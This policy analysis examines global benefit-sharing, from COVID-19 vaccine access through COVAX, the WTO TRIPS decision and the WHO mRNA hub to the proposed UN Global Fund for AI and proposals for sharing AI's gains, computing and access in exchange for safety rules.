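The best-known estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022). Watson, Barnsley and colleagues fitted a model of the epidemic to 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. Because many deaths went unreported, they also used excess mortality (deaths above the number expected in a normal year), which raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

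The benefits were very unequal. Vaccines prevented about 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 3 in low-income ones. Watson and colleagues then estimated how many more deaths countries would have avoided by meeting the official targets:

| Target for the end of 2021 | Countries that missed it | Additional deaths prevented | Of these, in low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
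| COVAX: 20 percent fully vaccinated in donor-funded countries | 41 | 156,900 | 81,750 |
| WHO: 40 percent fully vaccinated in every country | 96 | 599,300 | 200,000 |

Even the larger figure adds only 3 percent to the 19.8 million. But in low-income countries, meeting the WHO target would have more than doubled the number of deaths prevented.

The estimate of 19.8 million deaths prevented may be too high. The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, but they would probably have kept more restrictions. It also assumes that the risk of death at a given age was the same everywhere. In low-income countries, the estimate is about nine times higher when based on excess mortality rather than reported deaths, and much of the excess mortality data comes from another model because many deaths there went unregistered.

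The figures for the missed targets may understate what faster sharing could have achieved. Watson and colleagues multiplied each country's vaccinations by a constant factor across the year, so a country that vaccinated mostly in November still does so in their scenario, but with more doses. On the other hand, the model adds these doses without taking them from any other country. If they had come from rich countries, some people there might have died, although few would have if the doses would otherwise have gone to healthy young adults.

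### The evaluations and the case for COVAX

Cooper and colleagues concluded that COVAX had been too optimistic about rich countries and manufacturers, and lacked the market power to compete with them. Donors and industry had shaped COVAX's early design, with little involvement from the countries that would depend on it. Its staff had chosen speed over consultation, which was understandable in April 2020 but made it harder to keep those countries' trust when deliveries were late.

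For the next pandemic, they advise assuming that rich countries will serve themselves first. A future scheme should focus on countries that cannot buy vaccines for themselves, have money available to place orders before vaccines are proven, and make companies disclose each customer's place in the queue. Disclosure would show which customers had been moved ahead of a poor country, though it would not improve that country's place.

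Defenders of COVAX can point out that its first deliveries came less than three months after Britain began vaccinating, whereas poor countries usually wait years for a new vaccine. COVAX generally paid the lowest prices on the market for poorer countries' doses. It also delivered about 25 times as many doses as WHO had distributed after the 2009 influenza pandemic. Gavi estimates that COVAX's doses had prevented 2.7 million deaths in donor-funded countries by the end of 2022.

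RTI International largely shares this view of the later years. It reports that the share of people in donor-funded countries who had completed their first course of vaccine rose from 28 to 52 percent between January and November 2022. But it finds that COVAX did not fully achieve its aim of equal access. The consultancy Itad worked on both evaluations and Gavi was among the clients for both, which makes their criticism more convincing than their praise.

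The case for COVAX is strong if the alternative was every poor country bidding alone. But COVAX is much weaker evidence that voluntary pooling can produce equal access in a shortage, because it worked best once vaccines were no longer scarce.

### From a broad waiver to a narrow decision

While COVAX was trying to buy vaccines, some governments wanted the right to make them. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement requires members to protect patents and other intellectual property. A government can already issue a compulsory licence, which lets a manufacturer use a patent without the owner's consent. But the product normally has to go mainly to the domestic market, so compulsory licences do little for a small country with no factory.

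India and South Africa proposed a much broader suspension in October 2020. According to South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver* (2022), 65 members sponsored it and more than 100 supported it. Most rich countries opposed it. The United States announced its support in May 2021, but the EU proposed relying on compulsory licences instead. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* explains that the EU's approach became the core of the text that ministers adopted on 17 June 2022.

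| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 | Vaccines, with their ingredients and production processes |
| Who may use it | All WTO members | Developing countries |
| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets | Mainly patents |
| Duration | Until the pandemic no longer required it | Five years, which the WTO may extend |

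SIPLA's *Position Statement of 5 July 2022 on the Decision of the WTO* (2022), by researchers linked to Germany's Max Planck Society, argues that the decision mainly clarified what governments could already do and waived no rights as such. The real change was to let a country export more of what it made under a compulsory licence.

A government that uses the decision must notify the WTO, whose secretariat tracks these notices in its *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026). No factory is known to have made a COVID-19 vaccine under the decision. A commentator quoted in IPWatchdog's *WTO Announces COVID Vaccine Waiver Deal That Virtually No One Wants* (2022) had expected this, reasoning that a new vaccine would take two or three years to reach the market, which would leave only a few years to sell it under the decision. The decision expires in June 2027 unless members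 extend it.

The narrower version went unused, but this does not show that the original proposal would also have failed. Ministers adopted it 18 months after vaccination began, when there was already a surplus of vaccines. A company considering building a factory in late 2020 would have faced a very different market.

### The failed extension to tests and treatments

Ministers gave themselves six months, until 17 December 2022, to decide whether to include tests and treatments (Oireachtas, 2022), but they missed the deadline. The sponsors resubmitted their proposal in December 2023, according to the WTO's *TRIPS Council Draft Report Waiver*, but members could not reach consensus. The South African lawyer Fatima Hassan called the outcome a "slap in the face", Medical Brief reported in *WTO Trips talks failure 'a slap in the face'*. No intellectual property question was up for decision at the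 WTO's March 2026 ministerial conference (South Centre, *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026).

The extension might have mattered more than the vaccine decision. Generic manufacturers can usually copy an antiviral pill without the original company's help, so a patent is often the main thing stopping them. Pfizer and Merck had licensed generic versions of their COVID-19 pills for about 100 countries each, but the licences left out many middle-income countries, which had the most to gain from the extension.

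### Patents, know-how and factories

Supporters of the original waiver argued that patents discouraged manufacturers from investing, because a company could build a plant and then lose a patent lawsuit. The drug industry replied that patents were not the main obstacle. Its international federation blamed trade barriers, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *WTO waives intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines*. Companies also said that few factories had the equipment, ingredients and trained staff to make the new vaccines.

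A patent describes an invention but not everything a company learns about producing it reliably. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions inside tiny droplets of fat. A manufacturer has to make the droplets the same size in every batch, find suppliers for unusual ingredients, and prove to regulators that the process works. Engineers who have done this can teach it to a new manufacturer in months. Without their help, the manufacturer has to rediscover much of it.

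In May 2020, WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool, through which companies could voluntarily license patents, data and know-how to manufacturers elsewhere. Herder and Benavides (2024) report in *‘Our project, your problem?’* that the industry and the Gates Foundation fiercely opposed it. The pool obtained some licences from public research institutes and, in 2023, one from the Taiwanese vaccine maker Medigen, but none from the companies behind the leading vaccines. Those companies could sell everything they made and had little reason to train competitors.

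In June 2021, WHO selected Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, as the hub of a programme to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in other countries to make it. WHO had hoped that Moderna or Pfizer would help. They did not, so Afrigen had to work out the process independently, according to *A passion to change the landscape and drive a renaissance*, a study of the hub.

Afrigen had its own candidate vaccine within about six months. Getting from there to a reliable production process took far longer:

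- In September 2024 the hub completed its first transfer of the technology, to the South African manufacturer Biovac, according to WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*.
- In May 2026, almost five years after its selection, Afrigen received a certificate to make material for early clinical trials, as Cullinan (2026), in *‘Failure was Never an Option’*, reported. It has yet to bring a vaccine to market.

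Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so patents cannot explain most of this delay. By contrast, AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute in June 2020 and shared the process, and the institute was supplying doses by January 2021. The comparison is imperfect because the Serum Institute already had some of the world's largest vaccine factories and the AstraZeneca vaccine used a different technology. But the difference between seven months and five years is large enough to suggest that a company's cooperation mattered more than permission to ignore its patents.

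This supports the industry's account of the problem more than it supports the industry's conclusion. Know-how was scarce partly because companies kept it secret, and trade secrets are also a form of intellectual property. Even the broad waiver would only have stopped companies from suing over trade secrets, and could not have made Moderna's engineers train Afrigen's. Governments had a better opportunity in 2020, when the United States was paying billions of dollars to develop and buy vaccines and could have made technology transfer a condition of the money.

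### What the hub can do now

The mRNA programme run by WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool had 14 manufacturing partners besides its hub by May 2025, in countries including Argentina and Vietnam. Its second phase runs from 2026 to 2030. According to the Medicines Patent Pool (2025), the aim is for at least ten countries to sustain their own mRNA production and together be able to make up to 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic.

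Herder and Benavides, who interviewed 35 people connected with the programme, are less enthusiastic. They found that the conditions on affordability were weak, so a partner could receive the technology and still charge high prices. They also found that WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool kept tight control of the programme. Brazil's state-owned Bio-Manguinhos, which was developing its own mRNA technology, had applied to be a regional hub but learned on a visit to Cape Town in 2022 that it would be an ordinary partner.

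The more immediate problem is finding customers. Cullinan reports that the partners' products will probably cost more than those of large companies that already supply the world market. Governments that support local production in principle may still buy the cheaper vaccines. If they do, the factories could close or lose their trained staff before the next pandemic.

Biovac's plans show one way to stay in business. The company is building a plant in Cape Town that should bring its total capacity to 500 million doses a year, and it obtained a €75 million loan from the EU's investment bank in November, according to ABC News' *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (2026). The plant is due by 2028 and will first make an oral cholera vaccine, then vaccines for polio, pneumonia and meningitis, according to Burger's *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine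 production facility* (2026). None of these vaccines depends on mRNA, but they have buyers every year. Income from them could keep engineers and inspectors employed, although Biovac would still need regular mRNA work to keep its staff practiced in it.

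## Raising money for a global AI fund

Biovac could borrow from a development bank because it will have vaccines to sell. The countries furthest behind in AI have little to offer a lender, so the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a fund that would give them grants. He aims to raise $3 billion, all from voluntary contributions. As of 5 December 2026, the fund did not exist, and no government or company appears to have publicly promised it any money.

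### How the proposal took shape

The idea comes from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres appointed in 2023. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. Its proposals for sharing the benefits of AI included two that would supply practical help:

- A capacity development network would link training and research centres in different regions. Through them, officials, researchers and entrepreneurs could get expertise, computing time and training data.
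- A global fund for AI would pool money and donated services. It would provide shared computing power, data sets, testing tools and a library of models to countries that could not afford their own.

The experts wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", which means giving every country a minimum capacity. They did not expect the fund to help poor countries catch up with the leaders.

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology, in the same month, but they did not create the fund. According to *Objective 5.9*, a United Nations page that tracks the compact, they asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" in consultation with potential contributors. This ruled out a compulsory charge before anyone had proposed an amount.

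Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. He set a target of $3 billion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and pointed out that this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

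### What the money would buy

The 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers by AI capacity. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few specialists and usually no national AI plan. The fund would help a group of them reach tier 1 within two to four years. By then, a country should have some computing equipment in its universities or government institutions and be testing AI in areas such as health and farming.

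To get there, the fund would pay for:

- Computing: a small local facility with data storage, supplemented by rented cloud services.
- Data: collections in local languages and on local subjects, such as crops and diseases.
- Models: mainly open models that local developers can adapt, because training a large model from scratch costs too much.
- Training: courses for officials, students and workers.
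- Planning: a national AI strategy, which 84 percent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024, and a national centre to manage shared equipment.

The UN classifies 92 member states as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million, or about $8 million a year for four years. If a country spent a third of its $33 million on AI chips, at an illustrative $50,000 each including servers and cooling, it could buy about 220. That would be enough to adapt and run open models, but far too few to train a leading one.

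Recent evidence partly supports this modest aim. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI found in November 2026 that applications designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture had already brought documented benefits. But the panel also found that AI systems perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. Paying native speakers to write test questions might therefore help some countries more than buying extra chips.

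The evidence on training is weaker. The United Nations report cites a German programme for policymakers and says over 87 percent of its graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. Governments that sent officials on the course were probably already planning a strategy, and the report does not compare them with governments that did not take part.

The fund would also be temporary. Chips soon become outdated, and electricity and engineers cost money every year, so a country would need another source of income once the grants stopped. The report predicts that development banks will be more willing to lend by then. That is plausible for a country whose facility attracts paying users, but less so for one that uses it mainly for public services.

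### Where the donations would come from

Governments and charitable foundations would provide the core of the money. The report adds several less familiar options:

- Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions.
- Exchanges for cryptocurrencies and other digital assets could make similar donations.
- Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants.
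- Donor governments could promise payments over many years, and a financial institution could sell bonds backed by those promises to raise the money at once.
- Creditors could cancel part of a poor country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI capacity.

A company with $400 billion of relevant sales a year would donate $40 million at the lower platform rate and $200 million at the higher one. Raising $3 billion in a year would take 15 companies of that size donating at the higher rate. Guterres's comparison with a single company's revenue makes the target look easier to reach than it would be under his own proposal, because even the higher rate is only 0.05 percent of relevant sales.

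The bonds would let the fund spend donors' money sooner but would not increase the total. If donors promised $100 million a year for 15 years, a bond sale at 4 percent interest could raise about $1.1 billion immediately, and the donors would pay $1.5 billion in total. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, used this method to nearly double its funding in its first five years. The method suits vaccines well because a child vaccinated early is protected for years, but it is less suited to AI chips because donors could still be paying for them long after a country had replaced them.

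Debt relief has a different drawback. A country that owes $20 million would no longer have to repay it, but would have to find $20 million for AI in its own budget. If it was unlikely to repay the debt anyway, it would gain a new expense and little relief.

Companies could also contribute computing credits or courses, or provide services at or below market rates in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. This gives them a commercial reason to take part, but recipients might come to depend on one supplier. The fund would need a rule for valuing these contributions. Computing time with a list price of a million dollars may cost the company much less to provide, so counting it as a million dollars in cash would exaggerate how much the fund had raised.

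### Why contributions would be voluntary

The simplest reason is that governments asked only for voluntary options. The UN can require its members to pay dues but cannot tax companies. A compulsory charge would need a treaty or a set of matching national laws, and the countries where the largest AI companies are based could refuse to adopt either. Donations could begin as soon as one donor was ready.

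The report's own examples show the drawback of that choice. One is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Governments imposed that charge by law. The other example, the universal service funds that extend telephone networks to remote areas, depends largely on compulsory payments by telecoms companies. The Cali Fund for gene sequences is a closer precedent for corporate donations, and it has received almost nothing.

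Voluntary contributions from governments have done much better. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, most of it from government pledges. However, it could show donors how many people it had treated, and the United States has been its largest donor. An AI fund's results would be harder to measure, and it is unlikely to have American support for now.

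Governments choose whether to back Gavi's bonds, but those that do sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. An AI fund could ask donors for similar commitments, which would make its income more predictable without requiring a universal levy.

### What governments have said and done since

Developing countries have pushed hardest for funding. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted the outcome of a 20-year review of its work on the information society. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, the Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, had wanted stronger commitments on AI training and technology transfer, while the EU and others preferred to keep the approach in the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly settled on an internal UN task force that will study how to finance digital development generally and report in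 2027 (ITU, *WSIS+20 Review*). It also asked a UN working group to map existing AI training programmes and identify gaps, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

The next opportunity was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July 2026. In a statement for the G77 and China, Uruguay called for "operationalizing innovative voluntary financing options" and described financing as an integral part of AI governance (Group of 77, 2026). It did not name the proposed fund, suggest an amount or ask for a levy. The South Centre, the developing countries' think tank, explicitly called for the fund in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026).

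China supports the voluntary options through that joint statement, but it has also built its own channels. In 2024 it sponsored a non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which had over 140 sponsors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. China may prefer to spend money through that organization, where it would have more influence over who receives help and which technology they use.

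The United States has been wary of giving the UN a larger role. In February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote before the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neither intervention was about the fund, but a government that resists a UN advisory panel seems unlikely to pay for a UN spending programme, especially when it is promoting exports of American AI to the countries the programme would help.

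In Geneva, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law, which the G77's statement did not mention. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, argues that universal access to AI was the one recurring theme that could produce actual commitments.

It has not done so yet. The co-chairs published a summary of the meeting on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists "sustained investment" among the measures the co-chairs considered essential, but gives no amount and does not say who should pay. The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs will be expected to work towards common understandings on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum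 for AI Governance* (2026). Those priorities could include financing.

Others have announced larger sums. An African summit resolved in early 2025 to establish a $60 billion AI fund, 20 times Guterres's target, and the EU launched a €200 billion investment plan. The United Nations report warns that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might receive nothing from the recent initiatives.

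### How earlier technology funds fared

Governments have tried to finance technology for poorer countries through voluntary funds before, with disappointing results.

| Fund | Target | Money received |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Fund for Science and Technology for Development, 1979 | $250 million for 1980–81 | Less than $50 million |
| Digital Solidarity Fund, 2005 | 1 percent of participating authorities' technology contracts | A few million euros |
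| UN Technology Bank for least developed countries, opened 2018 | No comparable headline sum | A few million dollars a year |
| Proposed Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | None, and no known pledges |

The 1979 fund came out of a UN conference in Vienna. Developing countries had asked for a fund that would grow to $2 billion by 1985. They accepted a much smaller target for the first two years and expected a more permanent arrangement to follow. Rich countries agreed to the target, but no country had to pay a particular share, so each could give little and still say it supported the fund. The permanent arrangement fell far short of the original plan.

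Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed the Digital Solidarity Fund during the UN's summit on the information society. It operated as a foundation in Geneva, outside the UN. It was meant to raise money mainly through a rule that public authorities could adopt when buying digital equipment, which required the winning supplier to give the fund 1 percent of the contract's value. Authorities could choose whether to adopt the rule, but a company that wanted the contract had to accept it, so the fund could collect from companies without a treaty. Hardly any authorities adopted the rule, however, and the fund closed within about five years.

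The Technology Bank helps the least developed countries assess their needs and runs small projects. Its host, Türkiye, promised $2 million a year for the first five years, and few other governments have given much. A committed host can evidently keep an institution open, but its support alone does not provide enough money to change what poor countries can afford.

The AI fund has some advantages over its predecessors. The companies it would ask for money are far richer, and governments are paying much more attention. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. But many of those speakers were worried about controlling AI, and the 1979 fund also began with broad political support. A better sign would be a few governments agreeing on how much each will pay.

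### What the AI proposals kept and dropped

The proposed fund shares some aims with the older resource regimes but has a much weaker legal basis. The table compares the fund with the seabed regime.

| | Seabed regime | Proposed Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to the resource | The minerals belong to mankind as a whole | None; companies keep their models and equipment |
| Condition for using it | A contract with the Authority | None |
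| Source of income | Compulsory payments by contractors | Donations |
| Recipients' claim | States are entitled to equitable sharing | Countries apply for grants |
| Who decides | Member states, with vetoes for the main interest groups | A committee including donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients |

The AI fund would keep the priority for poorer countries, the emphasis on training and technology, and the pooling of money. It would require countries to submit proposals, as would the Common Heritage Fund planned for the seabed. It would drop the claim of ownership and the compulsory payments, so it would have no power to withhold anything from a company that did not pay.

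Dropping the ownership claim makes the fund much easier to start. Nobody has to decide which models belong to mankind, trace how companies use them or negotiate a royalty. The fund could help countries before AI companies made any profit, whereas the seabed regime still has no mining revenue to share after decades. But recipients would have no right to the money, and donors could stop giving if they lost interest.

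Governments can require payments without claiming ownership. Under the high-seas biodiversity agreement, developed members must pay into a special fund whether or not their companies use marine life. An AI treaty could charge its richer members in the same way, but it could not charge countries that did not join.

The South Centre would restore an ownership claim by treating national data used to train AI as a sovereign resource from which developing countries should benefit. This resembles the Nagoya Protocol's approach to plants and microbes. The claim might give a government some leverage over health records or other data it has not yet released, but much less over public web pages that companies have already copied. The South Centre lists this demand separately from the fund, so companies that used the data would not automatically have to pay into the fund.

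## Applying the models to AI

Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements than the UN's voluntary fund, including common ownership of AI's basic components and a deal that gives countries access to AI in exchange for accepting safety rules. AI resembles gene sequences in some respects and scarce vaccines in others, but it has little in common with ore on the seabed, so some lessons from the older regimes apply to it better than others.

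### From common property to a share of the proceeds

Khong and Su Wai Mon (2023), two legal scholars in Malaysia, have adapted the common heritage principle most directly. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, they would apply it to AI's components: data, the algorithms that learn from it, and the resulting models. They would free certain AI technologies from intellectual property rights so that more people could experiment with them.

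Making AI components open to everyone would be closer to the 1983 agreement on seeds than to the seabed regime, because it would not create an authority to collect payment. It would also share a weakness of that agreement, which was that foreign companies could profit from free seeds more than farmers could. A company with 100,000 chips can do far more with a free algorithm than a university with ten. The university would still gain something, as poor countries did from the open exchange of seeds.

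Clare and colleagues describe three routes that do not start from ownership: sharing resources, access or financial proceeds. Sharing resources could include a common pool of computing power, cloud credits, or a public trust that licenses data to developers for a percentage of revenue. Resources depend on one another, so chips are of little use to a country without engineers or reliable electricity.

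Sharing access mostly means lowering prices. In early 2025 a $20 monthly subscription to OpenAI's ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less there, as streaming services do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

Governments could share the gains from AI by taxing AI profits and spending the money on foreign aid. Alternatively, a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends. This would need no new tax, but someone would have to supply the capital. A 0.1 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $1 billion, and would bring in nothing until the company paid dividends or the fund sold its shares.

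The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, in December 2025. The framework combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and training, and also aims to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. The older regimes addressed this problem much less, except where they dealt with pathogens.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) includes more specific ideas from a related workshop. One is a public stock of models and multilingual data, with India's supercomputers as a possible first hub. Another is a patent pool for important AI techniques, like the pools drug companies have formed for some medicines. The COVID-19 pool is a discouraging precedent because the makers of the leading vaccines stayed out and kept their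 know-how to themselves. A patent pool would probably help even less with AI because a new developer also needs computing power and data.

### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, which researchers proposed in 2019, AI developers would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Clare and colleagues explain that the threshold could be a noticeable fraction of world economic output. If it were 0.1 percent, a developer would owe nothing until its annual profit passed roughly $120 billion.

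The promise is easy to make because most companies expect never to reach the threshold. Pardo used similar reasoning when he asked governments to act before anyone had a seabed mine to defend. But the more a company would owe, the more reason it has to get out of the promise. The Moon Agreement also postponed the difficult terms until exploitation was close, and the states most likely to exploit the Moon never joined.

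OpenAI's early structure had a similar aim. It capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a nonprofit. By early 2025 the company was planning to drop the cap to attract investors, and it did so that October. A legally binding clause would be harder to abandon, but directors might have to justify signing it to shareholders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. That status does not oblige it to give away profits above any level.

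### Access as an inducement to accept safety rules

Some proposals treat benefit-sharing as one side of a trade. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless it also offers access to the technology. Its model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology.

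Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a trade might work:

1. Governments require companies to report their largest training runs, assess the risks and submit to independent tests.
2. An international agency checks that countries apply these rules. It also has a mandate to promote research, access and benefit-sharing.
3. Under a separate agreement, only countries that comply may import the most advanced chips.

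Belfield's plan has an enforcement advantage over the seabed regime. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore withhold chips from a country that broke the rules. Belfield acknowledges that this advantage depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge amounts of computing power.

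Whether this counts as sharing depends on what countries could get without the agreement. A government that can already buy advanced chips would gain nothing from a treaty that restricts sales and then offers the same chips to members. Clare and colleagues warn that powerful states could create new controls simply to have something to trade. The offer would be more generous if it included money or subsidised computing.

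The trade would also favour countries that could undermine the agreement by staying out. A state with cheap power and enough capital to host a large, unregulated data centre could ask for a good deal in return for joining. A state with frequent blackouts could ask for less, because it has much less to give up.

### The critics' case

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, fear that sharing will strengthen the United States and China, which control most of the technology and compete for allies. They point to the weak record of benefit-sharing in global health and space. Wiaterek later helped write the Oxford framework, so their argument is for changing the terms of benefit-sharing rather than abandoning it.

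A health ministry might get free use of a foreign AI model and build its appointment system, medical records and staff training around it. After five years, switching would be expensive, and the supplier's government could threaten to cut off access unless the country supported it in an unrelated dispute. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, calls access "fragile and reversible" because a small number of providers can withdraw it. Imported systems may also suit local needs poorly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes countries adopting systems that developers trained and optimised for very different societies.

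The critics are right about the risk of dependence, but refusing a sharing scheme would not remove it. The ministry might buy the same model commercially and become just as dependent, while paying full price and having no treaty rights. A scheme should therefore guarantee continued access and help countries keep an alternative. COVAX recipients had no guarantee of continued access when India stopped vaccine exports.

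### Companies made AI

Unlike seabed minerals, AI models already have owners, so a treaty declaring the models common property would take rights away from those owners. Governments would have to compensate the owners or defend the taking in court.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer the most developed moral reply in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because its developers draw on a "global tree of knowledge". Today's AI depends on centuries of mathematics and science, and on schools, power grids, miners and public data around the world.

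The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this kind of reasoning. He argued that if your neighbours set up a public entertainment system, happening to hear it does not oblige you to give them a day's work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike someone who happens to hear the system, deliberately collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

Developers can answer that they already pay through wages, taxes and purchases. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments fairly reward everyone who contributed, including miners and teachers. They also accept that nobody could measure each person's contribution, and they take this as a reason to share the benefits with everyone.

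Their argument supports some duty to share but does not determine its size. It applies to other transformative technologies too, so a government would still have to explain why it charged AI companies and not, for example, drug companies. It also does not give any state legal title to a model. In practice, a charge would rest on a government's power to tax or regulate companies that operate in its territory, which is the power South Africa used for rooibos.

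Common ownership fits better where public money pays for the model. ICT4Peace cites Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, as an example of a public good. Several governments could finance a model together and place it under a common body from the start, so no company would lose property.

### Copies are cheap but computing is scarce

Once a developer releases a model, people can copy it as easily as a gene sequence, but running it for millions of users takes chips and electricity, which are limited. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

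A scheme to share computing could borrow from the influenza framework, under which vaccine makers promise WHO a percentage of their output as they produce it. Suppose a cloud company with 500,000 AI chips reserved 2 percent of its capacity for poorer countries. Those countries could use 10,000 chips at any time, as many as about 45 countries could buy if each spent a third of an equal share of the proposed UN fund. The promise would have to cover a share of total capacity, because a promise of spare capacity would provide the least computing during a shortage. COVAX's donations similarly arrived once rich countries had more than they needed.

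Computing is easier to deliver than vaccines because users can reach it over the internet, and it needs no refrigeration and does not expire. But about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. A contract with a cloud company also would not bind the data centre's host government, which could restrict foreign use in an emergency. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) recommends binding access rights, clauses to ensure continuity and jointly governed infrastructure. A data centre in a recipient's own region would offer more protection than a contract alone, although it would still need imported replacement chips.

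### Sharing dangerous capabilities

Sharing advanced AI models can pose security risks to other countries that sharing seabed royalties does not. A model could help someone attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon, and the harm could cross borders. Sharing the technology might also bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders to join a race, leaving less time for safety testing. Clare and colleagues note that a credible promise of money or finished products could instead discourage a country from joining, because it would lose less by staying out.

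Developers can reduce misuse by keeping a model on their own servers, where they can monitor users and block dangerous requests. If they release the model itself, they cannot recall it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing such technology and suggest providing useful tools and services instead.

The controls that let a provider stop a terrorist also let it cut off a government, which conflicts directly with self-determination. A treaty could reduce the conflict by listing the permitted reasons for a cut-off, requiring notice except in emergencies, and allowing an appeal to an independent body. Countries could also keep a less capable open model as a backup. A government that mainly wants income can avoid the problem by taking its share as money.

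*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled international flows of computing power, algorithms and data, modelled on the technology-transfer provisions of the WTO's TRIPS agreement. Those provisions require rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but do not require any company to transfer it. Experience with mRNA vaccines suggests that the incentives would have to be large to persuade a leading AI developer to train a competitor.

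### What poorer countries can withhold

Indonesia had leverage over vaccine makers because they needed its latest virus samples and could not easily get substitutes. Poorer countries have several things that AI companies want, but few that the companies both need and cannot easily replace.

Data most resembles a virus sample when it is new and private. A government might license hospital scans, crop records or recordings of a language that is rare online, and ask for computing time or a share of revenue in return. It has little power over web pages that developers have already copied. Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which reduces their need for some new material. Patients may reasonably object if their government trades their records for computing time.

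Minerals give leverage only to countries that dominate the supply. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the supply of rare earth metals as an example of a highly concentrated market exposed to politics. China is the main producer, so most poor countries cannot use rare earths as leverage. A country with a large share of another metal could restrict exports, but it would lose income at once and might hurt carmakers more than AI companies.

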